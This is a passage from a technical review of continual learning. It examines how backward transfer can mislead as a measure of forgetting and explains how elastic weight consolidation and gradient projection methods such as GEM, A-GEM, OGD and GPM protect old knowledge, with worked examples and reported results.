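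Ganguli's forgetting measure also differs from the 2018 measure by Chaudhry and colleagues. Ganguli's compares perplexity just after learning with the worst value at any later stage, so it includes a temporary loss from which the model recovers. The 2018 measure excludes such a loss but includes the disappearance of a temporary gain.

### Models with little to lose

A network that stays at chance throughout has a BWT of zero, and methods with this problem appear in published comparisons. In *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), for example, the method with the least negative BWT had an accuracy close to chance on handwritten digits. On a long sequence, a network that has lost the ability to learn can look stable because nothing changes any more.

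*MANGO* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-100 when the network sees each new image only once. A replay method called ER-ACE had a BWT of +0.5 points, but achieved this by sacrificing accuracy. Plain sequential training had a BWT of −31 points, and ordinary replay had −47. Ranking the methods by BWT alone would suggest that ordinary replay makes forgetting worse. The paper therefore uses accuracy for its main comparisons.

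Atmuri and Bhogarajula guard against this problem by first checking that a model has learned enough to beat a simple table that predicts each byte from the one before. Their first transformer baselines, trained on 150,000 bytes, failed this test on every domain because they had overfitted. Atmuri and Bhogarajula discarded those runs and increased the training data to 3.8 million bytes, after which the baselines passed. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) reports the share of tasks on which the model reached a set level of competence. If that share is low, a small BWT is little evidence that the model resists forgetting.

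A low starting score limits how far a model's score can fall, even when the model has learned something. The study of vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, found this problem in its own metric. In one experiment on ten varied tasks, the models could replay only a tiny sample of old data. GR00T, a large pre-trained model, succeeded about 85% of the time just after learning a task and had an NBT of 77 points. A small model trained from scratch succeeded 37% of the time and had an NBT of 34 points. GR00T's NBT was more than twice as high, yet both models had lost about nine tenths of their initial success rate.

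*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* therefore adds a normalised version that divides each loss by the score just after learning, so that a fall to zero always counts as 1. This helps, but the measure has to leave out tasks that score zero just after learning, and it ignores chance accuracy. A model that falls from 60% to 50% on two-choice questions has forgotten everything it learned, but its normalised loss is only 0.17.

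### Frozen models

A fully frozen network has a BWT of zero. Some architectures freeze only the parts that served earlier tasks and add or assign new parts for each new task. Their BWT is also zero by construction, provided that the model uses the right parts for each input, so BWT cannot rank them.

Malagón and colleagues used seven variants of the video game Freeway to compare four methods that keep each task's solution intact. None of the four forgot anything, so the differences in their final average success rates, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.94, came entirely from how well they learned. Freezing a task's weights also rules out any later improvement on that task.

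Freezing a model late in training preserves any forgetting that has already happened. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) compares three methods on a sequence of brain-scan data sets. The version with elastic weight consolidation did not change in the final stage, yet it had the worst BWT of the three on mean squared error.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model has learned ten old tasks. If nine are unaffected and one falls from 95% to 5%, the average loss is 9 points. It is also 9 points if every task falls by 9, which may be tolerable where the loss of one whole skill is not. *CFA* (2026) makes the difference visible with a worst-k curve, which shows the average change for the single worst-affected benchmark, then for the worst two, and so on up to the full set. In the first case the curve starts at −90 points and climbs towards −9, and in the second it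 is flat. (The paper itself uses relative changes instead of points.)

Gains can also cancel losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports forgetting and backward transfer separately for language models that were trained further on code. For a model with 32 billion parameters, forgetting on language tasks was 7.4 and backward transfer was 7.8, so a net figure would have shown almost no change. *Replay on Demand* (2026) prevents this cancellation by counting any improvement in a capability as zero forgetting. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) does the same for its main forgetting measure but also publishes the original values. Publishing both is better because, when scores vary randomly around no change, setting gains to zero leaves only the falls, which then look like forgetting.

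### Task order

The order of tasks can change which method looks best. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) tests models that predict where road users will move, on all 24 orders of four data sets. The error is the distance in metres between the predicted and actual end points, so a positive BWT means forgetting. With the order A, B, D, C, plain sequential training had a BWT of 4.98 metres and a replay method called DER had 6.67. With A, D, B, C, plain training had 9.20 and DER had 3.38. Each figure averages three runs with a wide spread, so plain training's lead in the first order may be chance, but DER's lead in the second is much larger than the spread.

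Atmuri and Bhogarajula tested their architecture on only three of the 120 possible orders of five domains, which gave a BWT of +0.24, +0.33 and +0.44 bits per byte. The lowest value, +0.2353, matches the result of one run on the full 15 domains to four decimal places, so it may not have come from a five-domain run. The other two still differ by 0.11, about seven times the range across three random seeds on the full sequence.

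Some of the effect of task order on measured forgetting may come from the metric itself. *GRID* (2025) reports less forgetting when language models learn hard tasks first and easy ones last, and attributes this to better internal representations. But models usually score lower on hard tasks, so those scores have less room to fall, and the easy tasks come late, so there is less subsequent training to lower their scores.

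A handful of random orders may miss the extremes of performance. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) recommends reporting results both for random orders, for comparison with earlier work, and for orders chosen to show how far performance can vary.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

A large fall can also mislead, because BWT does not distinguish a skill that a model can recover quickly from one it has to learn again from the beginning. Early networks had already shown such quick relearning. The study of vision-language-action models retrained two models on tasks they seemed to have forgotten, using the original data. Pi0, a large pre-trained model, regained its old peak in 6–11% of the training steps it had first needed. A small model without robot pre-training needed 33–187%.

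*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures backward transfer in three ways: with the model's own output layer, with a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen activations, and by how well those activations separate the classes without any classifier. If the score falls with the output layer but not with the new classifier, the activations still contain the useful information, but the output layer no longer uses it correctly, so the skill is still lost to someone using the model as it is.

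### When later learning improves earlier tasks

A BWT of zero means that, on average, performance on old tasks is the same at the end of training as it was just after each task was learned. When BWT is measured in accuracy, a positive value means that later training improved average performance on old tasks, which is a stronger result. Positive BWT requires tasks that share something useful and a method that lets old solutions change. Some methods are designed to achieve it, including CUBER, a gradient projection method.

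A positive BWT still needs to be read alongside learning accuracy. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method had a BWT of +5 points with one pass over each task's data, +2 with two passes and −2 with five. By the identity given earlier, its learning accuracy was about 81% with one pass and 91% with five. Most likely, the network had only partly learned the old tasks after a single pass, and later rotations of the same digits served as further training on them.

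Asadi and colleagues report a larger gain, of 14.8 points, on a sequence of Android malware families. Their method averages the weights from before and after each new task. Its average accuracy was 66.1%, against 86.1% for a network trained on all the data together. Averaging the weights could lower accuracy on the newest task at first and let it rise later, which would produce a positive BWT without much real transfer. A comparison with a network trained on each task alone would help show whether this happened.

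### What a fair report should include

The full matrix is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it and see which tasks lost accuracy. If there are too many tasks to print it, the diagonal and the last row are enough to calculate average accuracy, learning accuracy and BWT, but not the best earlier score. Every summary figure needs its unit, sign convention and formula.

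The sequential model's scores can be compared with those of two reference models. One is a network trained separately on each task, which *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes in its metrics. If the sequential model scores lower than this network just after learning a task, protecting the old tasks may have reduced its plasticity. The other is a network trained jointly on all tasks, which shows how well the same architecture performs when it has all the data at once. Chaudhry and colleagues define "intransigence" as the joint model's score on a task minus the sequential model's score just after learning it. If a joint model scored 96% on task 3 in the earlier example, intransigence on that task would be 3 points.

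Results should also cover several random seeds and task orders, and report the spread as well as the average. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) uses ten seeds, includes a jointly trained model, and tunes the main settings of each competing method so that the new method does not look better just because the others were poorly tuned. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) tests every method on the same 11 task orders. It also finds that the ranking of methods can change with the number of trainable layers, so a comparison needs to state which parts of the network were frozen.

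## How does elastic weight consolidation protect old knowledge, and where does it fail?

The penalty term in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much a change in the weights damages an old task, which is the quantity ½ΔwᵀH_AΔw from the curvature analysis above. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and compared the penalty to a spring on each weight that pulls it back towards its old value. The important weights have stiffer springs.

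### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose a network learns task A from data D_A and then task B from data D_B. If the two data sets are independent once the weights are given, Bayes' rule says that

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training. The middle term, the posterior, contains all the information about task A. It gives the probability of each setting of the weights after seeing A's data, and it serves as the prior for task B. With the exact posterior, learning B after A would give the same answer as learning both together.

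Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on A's solution θ_A, a step known as the Laplace approximation. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so apart from a constant

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_A)$$

F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to changes in the weights, and near a good solution it approximates the curvature of A's loss. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) calls the exact matrix intractable for modern networks and, like EWC, keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. With that simplification, the loss during task B is

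$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2, \qquad d_i = \theta_i - \theta_{A,i}$$

where d_i is the distance that weight i has moved since task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The importance of a single weight is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta_A}$$

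To estimate a weight's importance, the researcher passes task A's examples through the trained network once more. For each example, the program computes how fast the log-probability of every possible answer changes with the weight, and squares the result. It then averages the squares over all the examples, weighting each answer by the probability the network gives it. Task A's data can then be deleted, leaving three numbers for each weight: its current value, its value after task A, and its importance.

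A third task raises the question of what to do with two old ones. The original method adds a separate penalty for each, centred on that task's own solution. Online EWC, as van de Ven and Tolias describe it, has a single penalty centred on the most recent solution, with one running estimate of importance:

$$\tilde F^{(k)} = \gamma \tilde F^{(k-1)} + F^{(k)}$$

The setting γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes the influence of older tasks fade. This version is also closer to the Bayesian argument, which requires only one penalty.

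Synaptic intelligence, a closely related method, measures during training how much each weight's changes contributed to reducing the loss, so it needs no extra pass over the data. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) argues that this measure also relies on what is contained in the Fisher information matrix.

### What the diagonal leaves out

The two-weight model from earlier shows the cost of keeping only the diagonal. After task A its weights are (0.5, 0.5), and task B then pulls the first weight to 0. If the model's prediction is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, A's Fisher matrix is the product of its input (1, 1) with itself:

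$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both diagonal entries are 1. With λ = 1, diagonal EWC minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

Nothing pulls the second weight away from 0.5. The first is pulled equally towards 0 and 0.5 and settles at 0.25. The model then predicts 0.75 for A, where the target is 1, and 0.25 for B, where the target is 0, so it has solved neither task. Tuning λ doesn't help, because the first weight settles at 0.5λ/(1 + λ) and the errors on the two tasks always add up to 0.5.

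With the full matrix, the penalty is ½λ(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². It is zero exactly where the two weights sum to 1, which is where A's prediction is correct. For any positive λ, training on B can therefore move the weights along that line to (0, 1), which solves both tasks. The off-diagonal entries encode the fact that lowering w₁ is harmless if w₂ rises by the same amount, but diagonal EWC discards those entries. Because the two diagonal entries are equal here, it does no better than an L2 penalty, which penalizes changes to every weight equally.

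This information can be kept without storing the full matrix. Here F has rank 1, meaning that it is the product of a single vector with itself, and storing that vector, (1, 1), would take no more room than storing the diagonal. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the Fisher of diffusion models, a type of image generator, is close to rank 1, and applies the same idea to them.

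### The first experiments and a replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on three tasks from Permuted MNIST. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the others. An L2 penalty protected the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks well and still performed well on the first. Its error grew only modestly over a longer series of permutations.

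They also compared the tasks' Fisher matrices to see whether the tasks used different weights. When the permutations scrambled only a small square in the middle of the image, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the permutations scrambled nearly the whole image, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. So a penalty can partly separate tasks inside an ordinary network, even though the network wasn't designed to separate them.

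In a harder second test, an agent learned ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to a maximum of 1 for human level. The agent's total never reached 1 out of 10 without EWC. With it, the agent learned to play several games, but its total stayed below that of ten separate networks.

EWC was not working alone here. The agent had a separate module that inferred which game it was playing, some weights reserved for each game, and a buffer of recent experience for each inferred game. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the penalty can do without a task identifier or stored examples. (Giving the agent the true label in place of the inferred one improved its score only modestly.)

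Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the Fisher estimate caused the remaining gap, and tested this by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that was smaller on important weights did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal Fisher estimate did contain information about importance. But noise restricted to directions that the estimate rated as irrelevant, which should have done no harm, did as much as the importance-scaled noise. The estimate had therefore rated some weights as free to change when changing them hurt performance.

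Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed part of its MNIST result. EWC again led to less forgetting than ordinary training or an L2 penalty over three permuted tasks, though it sometimes performed slightly worse on later ones. Over ten permuted tasks, its only clear advantage was in retaining the first. On ten tasks of rotated digits, it also performed better overall.

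The replication did not reach the original accuracy. Loke and colleagues suggest that their limited search for good settings or undisclosed training tricks may explain the gap. They also found a problem with the published procedure, which stopped training on a task when the error across all tasks so far began to rise. In their replication, this rule ended training on most tasks after about two passes over the data because the network was forgetting earlier tasks, not because it had finished learning the new one. The rule also needs data from the old tasks, which sequential training is supposed to do without.

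### Task boundaries, storage and stiffness

EWC fails the checklist's first condition because it is a penalty term, and the fourth because it needs a signal at the end of each task. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) criticised EWC for needing this signal after finding little difference, in most settings, between EWC and Adagrad, an ordinary optimiser that needs no such signal and takes smaller steps on weights with a history of large gradients.

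EWC's storage doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks. The original formulation adds a quadratic penalty for every task, but the sum of these penalties is also quadratic, so an implementation can merge them and keep only two extra numbers per weight. Online EWC also needs two. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is still 16 billion numbers, or 32 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reduces this storage by combining EWC with LoRA. It trains one shared adapter, merges it into the model after each task, and carries forward only the updated weights and a single accumulated Fisher.

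EWC's penalty for changing a weight also grows as tasks accumulate. If a weight has been equally important to t earlier tasks, and the new task's loss is just as curved, then with λ = 1 the weight moves only 1/(t + 1) of the way from its old value to the one the new task requires. It moves half the distance for the second task and a tenth for the tenth. *NORACL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear network of fixed size, in which the share of new information that EWC can store decays as a power law in the number of tasks.

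If the tasks really conflict over that weight, an average is a fair compromise, but diagonal EWC also compromises where a joint solution exists, as in the two-weight example. A γ below 1 limits the stiffness, but the earliest tasks gradually lose their protection. With γ = 0.9, for instance, the accumulated importance never exceeds ten tasks' worth, so the weight can always move at least an eleventh of the way toward the new task's optimum.

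### Why EWC fails when each task brings new classes

EWC's results depend heavily on what the network must do at test time. The table gives EWC's average accuracy over all tasks, with the gain over plain sequential training in brackets. The Permuted MNIST figures are from van de Ven and Tolias, and the others are from van de Ven and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
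|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 94.74% (+12.95) | 94.31% (+15.80) | 25.04% (+7.78) |
| Split MNIST | 99.06% (+14.74) | 63.03% (+2.90) | 20.64% (+0.75) |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 76.34% (+14.91) | 21.65% (+3.23) | 8.24% (+0.53) |

When the network is told which task an input belongs to, EWC comes close to the accuracy of joint training, though separate smaller networks with the same total number of weights did slightly better, scoring 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100. When the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen, EWC is barely distinguishable from no protection on these two benchmarks. Van de Ven and Tolias found that replaying a single stored example per class beat every penalty method they tested in this setting.

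Part of the problem is in the output layer. If a network learns to tell 0 from 1 and then trains on 2 and 3, the new training raises the scores of 2 and 3 and lowers those of 0 and 1. The penalty does little to stop this because it treats the output weights for 2 and 3 as unimportant. When elastic weight consolidation measured importance on images of 0 and 1, the probabilities of 2 and 3 were close to zero, and so were the gradients for their output weights. Those weights can therefore grow until 2 and 3 outscore the right answer even on old images, without the weights for 0 and 1 moving. *Continual Radar Intra-Pulse Modulation Recognition via Multiview Replay and Class-Balanced Classifier Fine-Tuning* describes this bias toward recent classes as a standard target for correction, usually by adjusting the output scores or weights after training.

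Van de Ven and colleagues suggest a more basic reason. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3, never sees 1 and 2 together. Even if it remembers the first distinction perfectly, it has not been trained to tell 1 from 2. They suspect that replay, or a separate template for each class, may be necessary.

Under either explanation, the quadratic approximation fails, not the Bayesian argument itself, since the exact posterior would give the same result as joint training. Task A's loss is nearly flat around a confident solution and climbs steeply only when a new class's score approaches the correct class's score. A parabola fitted at the flat bottom captures almost none of that climb.

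### Better Fisher estimates and better tuning

EWC's defenders reply that many published comparisons used a poor version of it. The original paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher information, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods in use. The exact calculation covers every possible answer for every example. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct answer. A cruder one, found in two popular software libraries, sums a whole batch's gradients before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel.

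The empirical Fisher shrinks too fast as the network becomes confident. If a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 99%, the exact average square of the gradient with respect to its output score is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. The empirical version is 0.01², or 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller. In the two-weight example, the empirical Fisher is exactly zero because the model fits A's target perfectly, so EWC would offer no protection at any λ. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports this problem in practice. When the Fisher came from a fully trained model, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect. The remedy was to compute the Fisher earlier, after ten passes over the data.

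In van de Ven's tests on a task-incremental split of CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher gave 84.91% accuracy, the batched shortcut 83.38% and no penalty 69.53%. The gap between the two estimates is modest next to standard errors of about 0.7 points on each, but the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods. A λ copied from another paper can therefore give almost no protection or nearly freeze the network. It also means little to compare published values, which range from 0.5 in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) to 400 in the Atari experiments and at least 10,000 in the final three-task tests by Loke and colleagues.

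Tuning explains at least one of the early negative results. Several studies, including the 2018 comparison with Adagrad, reported that EWC did poorly on task-incremental Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias reached 98.64% by trying values of λ several orders of magnitude larger. They acknowledge that choosing λ by its results on all the tasks requires data from all the tasks, some of which would be gone or not yet available in real sequential training.

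Changing λ cannot correct a Fisher that ranks the examples wrongly. Liu and Chang (2026) address this in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* by reversing the sign of the network's output scores while computing the Fisher, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. On CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks, final accuracy rose from 10.62% to 29.41%. In a test that began with 50 of 100 ImageNet classes and added the rest five at a time, it rose from 5.76% to 58.94%. Since half the classes came later, a score above 50% means that the network both retained old classes and learned new ones.

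These gains weaken the claim that penalties are useless in class-incremental learning, but their size is uncertain. Liu and Chang built their code on a library that van de Ven identifies as using the batched shortcut, so their baseline may have been an especially weak form of EWC. Even the improved version reached only 18% with 20 tasks on CIFAR-100.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, offers a more general correction that divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the network's output, so that well-learned examples count about as much as badly learned ones. This makes a large difference when some labels are wrong. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels flipped, mislabelled examples made up 78% of total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under the corrected one.

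On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of objects, the correction raised final accuracy by 2.00 points over ordinary EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data before running this test, which makes the result more convincing than most such comparisons. In an earlier round on the same images, which reported each method's best configuration, Liu and Chang's sign reversal scored 56.9%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary EWC, so the advantage of sign reversal evidently depends on the network and the data.

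### Trials in language models

EWC is difficult to apply in practice to a pre-trained language model, because the Fisher information should be computed from the old data and few people have access to the model's original training text. Researchers use substitute data instead, and their choice determines which abilities the penalty protects. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) groups EWC with methods that depend on auxiliary data.

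Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, tried this on a Google model with two billion parameters. They trained all its weights on Lithuanian web text and estimated the Fisher from MMLU, a set of exam questions in English. Without a penalty, the model got worse on English benchmarks and often on Lithuanian ones too. With EWC, it kept its performance on all seven English benchmarks and improved on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. It could still solve school mathematics problems, a skill the Lithuanian text hardly exercised, only when λ was above about a million.

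At the highest setting, 10¹², the model scored almost the same as before training, which suggests that it had barely changed. The intermediate settings gave encouraging results, with the model learning new material while retaining the old. But Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with any other method, so it is unclear whether the Fisher weighting produced these results. A uniform penalty or a lower learning rate might have done as well.

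A study that compared EWC with simpler methods was less favourable to it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on 8,000 questions, half of them about facts it did not know, and tracked its score on held-out questions, which peaked at about 0.93. With the best-balanced EWC setting, the held-out score ended at 0.826 and the model learned nearly all the new facts (0.948). Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights alike, ended at 0.804 with slightly less learning. A rank-64 LoRA adapter ended at 0.834 and learned about as much as EWC. Raising EWC's λ to 100,000 lifted the held-out score to 0.869 but cut learning of the new facts to 0.444. The paper attributes these results to weight penalties not accounting for which stored facts overlap with the new ones.

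Wiest also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on three language tasks in turn. EWC raised the final score from 0.576 to 0.597 and reduced forgetting from 0.114 to 0.076, which left about two thirds of it. The corrected Fisher had helped on images, but it performed about the same as the ordinary one in the held-out language test.

*Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025) compared EWC directly with replay in speech recognition. It adapted a model to clinical telephone calls and measured how much the model's word error rate rose on an older benchmark. The rate rose by 4.76 points with EWC alone, which was worse than with replay, and by 2.55 points with the two combined, the smallest increase of any method tested. On the new calls, the combination had nearly the same error rate as EWC alone, 34.66% against 34.55%.

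## How does gradient projection protect old knowledge, and what does it cost?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes harmful changes, but a large enough gain on the new task can still outweigh the penalty. Gradient projection instead removes the harmful component from each update before applying it. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) and a faster version, A-GEM, find that component by testing each update against stored examples. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) and gradient projection memory (GPM) store protected directions instead of examples.

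### Testing updates against stored examples

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's GEM stores the last few examples of each task. At every training step, it computes the new task's gradient g and, from the stored examples, a gradient g_k for each old task k. By the first-order formula given earlier, a small step against g raises task k's loss if g · g_k is negative. If none of these inner products is negative, GEM uses g unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces g with the closest vector whose inner product with every g_k is at least zero.

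This rule forbids increases in the old losses but allows decreases, so backward transfer (BWT) can be positive, as it was on the rotated digits. After one pass over each of those 20 tasks, GEM's average accuracy was 86%, compared with 55% for EWC. On CIFAR-100, storing more images raised GEM's accuracy from 48.7% with 200 images to 65.4% with 5,120, about a tenth of the training data. GEM also needs a fresh gradient for every old task at every step, so each step on the twentieth task requires 19 extra gradients.

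A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaces these separate tests with one. It draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the update becomes

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

The new vector is orthogonal to g_ref, so to first order the average loss on the batch stays the same. But the loss on a single old task can still rise when the average does not. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (−1, 1) and (3, 1), and the new task's gradient is (1, 0). The step would raise the first old task's loss, so GEM would alter the step. The average of the old gradients is (1, 1), whose inner product with (1, 0) is positive, so A-GEM would leave the step unchanged.

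Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used constraints because they expected a network trained directly on so few stored examples to overfit them. Later results suggest that this worry was exaggerated. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021), plain replay beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks with the same number of stored examples, scoring 87.24% against 83.56% on Permuted MNIST and 71.73% against 63.98% on Split CIFAR-100. If old examples are available, training on them seems to work better than testing updates against them, and projection is more useful when the examples can't be kept.

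### Storing directions instead of examples

Another weakness of GEM is that it can miss the harm done by the first step on a new task. In the two-weight model from earlier, training on task A ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient of A's loss is zero, so the first step on task B passes GEM's test. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step lowers A's prediction from 1 to 0.95. A's gradient is then no longer zero, and GEM removes the harmful part of every later step. Training ends at (0, 0.95), with B solved and A's prediction still at 0.95.

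OGD avoids this problem by storing the gradient of the network's score for the correct class instead of the gradient of the loss. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) points out that the loss gradient nearly vanishes for well-learned examples and so carries little information about them. In the two-weight model, the gradient of A's prediction is the input itself, (1, 1), however well the model fits.

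When a task ends, OGD computes these output gradients for a sample of its examples and makes them orthogonal to one another. With v₁, v₂ and so on for the stored directions, each later update uses

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i$$

A small step against g̃ still lowers the new task's loss, because g · g̃ equals the squared length of g̃. But if g lies entirely within the protected directions, g̃ is zero and the network learns nothing.

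Farajtabar and colleagues used OGD to train a small network on five permutations of MNIST in turn, storing 200 directions per task but no images. Accuracy on the first permutation ended at 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training, 64.5% for EWC and 85.5% for A-GEM.

The stored directions are correct only near the weights used to compute them, so OGD needs small steps and works less well as the weights move away. Saha and colleagues found that on ten permuted tasks, OGD's BWT worsened from −6 points with one pass over each task's data to −14 with five.

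Storage is a bigger obstacle for OGD. Each direction has as many numbers as the network has weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) explains that both memory and the work per update grow with the number of directions times the number of weights. For a model with eight billion parameters, 200 directions would take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per number, and every further task would add another 3.2 terabytes.

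### Gradient projection memory, step by step

GPM needs far less storage because it works on one layer at a time and protects directions in the layer's input. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple non-linear function. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top$$

where δ is the error signal that reaches the layer from above. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so training on an example changes W only along that example's input. To protect old tasks, it is enough to know which input directions they use. The procedure has five steps.

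1. When a task ends, pass a sample of its examples through the network and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. Saha and colleagues used between 100 and 300 examples per task.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to R. This produces a list of mutually orthogonal directions, starting with the one that accounts for most of the inputs' total squared length.
3. Keep the smallest number k of directions that together account for a chosen share ε of the total. If R_k is the best approximation of R that uses only k directions, the condition is ‖R_k‖² ≥ ε‖R‖². Saha and colleagues set ε between 0.95 and 1.
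4. Store these directions as the columns of a matrix M. During later tasks, replace each gradient G of that layer's weights with G − GMMᵀ, which removes everything along the stored directions.
5. After the next task, subtract the part of its inputs that M already covers and add new directions for what remains.

The proof that this protects old knowledge is short. Suppose an old input x lies entirely within the stored directions, so that MMᵀx = x. A training step changes W by −η(G − GMMᵀ). Multiplying this change by x gives −η(Gx − Gx), which is zero. The total change ΔW is a sum of such steps, so ΔWx = 0 and

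$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x = Wx$$

The layer's output for x is exactly unchanged. That output is the next layer's input, so the same argument applies there, and so on up to the network's final output. Unlike OGD's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on small steps.

This protection depends on the weight update being orthogonal to the old input x. Saha and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, where the update is a multiple of the projected gradient. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which can give the update a component along the protected directions. With Adam, the projection therefore has to come after the rescaling.

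In the two-weight model, the stored direction is task A's input, (1, 1), scaled to length 1. Task B's gradient starts at (0.5, 0). Removing its component along the stored direction, (0.25, 0.25), leaves (0.25, −0.25). Each step then lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 1 and A's prediction never changes. Training ends at (0, 1), which solves both tasks. Diagonal EWC solved neither because it left out the relationship between the two weights, which the direction (1, 1) preserves.

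### Running out of room

Later tasks cannot change the weights along any protected direction. In the two-weight model, the inputs from the first two tasks, (1, 1) and (1, 0), span the whole plane, so a third task couldn't change the weights at all.

Saha and colleagues recorded how quickly protected directions accumulate in a small network learning ten permutations of MNIST. The middle layer, which has 100 inputs, had 60 protected directions after the first task and 82 after the second. After the sixth, all 100 were protected, so the layer was frozen for the last four tasks. New learning had to happen mostly in the first layer, where 241 of 784 directions were still free at the end. Even so, average accuracy was 93.91%, against 96.70% for joint training, so the network still had enough capacity for ten tasks.

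Dissimilar tasks use up the space faster. In a sequence of five unrelated data sets (photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, letters and clothing), 78% of the space was protected by the end. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a full network can't learn anything new, which would rule out sequences of hundreds of such tasks. A full network also has a BWT near zero, but only because it can no longer change, like a frozen one.

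The stored matrices grow with each task until they reach a fixed maximum size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the maximum is 4,096 directions of 4,096 numbers each, the same size as a square weight matrix of that width. In the small MNIST network, the maximum was about seven times the number of weights.

### Errors that pass between layers

The proof assumes that old inputs lie exactly within the stored directions, but with ε below 1 they usually don't. A lower ε leaves more room for new tasks but allows more damage to old knowledge. Saha and colleagues varied ε on Split CIFAR-100 and found that as it rose, the network's outputs on old inputs changed less and backward transfer (BWT) improved.

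A small error in one layer also affects the layers above. Suppose later training changes a layer's weights from W to W′ and changes its input for some old example from x to x′. Its output before the non-linear function then changes by

$$W'x' - Wx = (W'-W)\,x + W'(x'-x)$$

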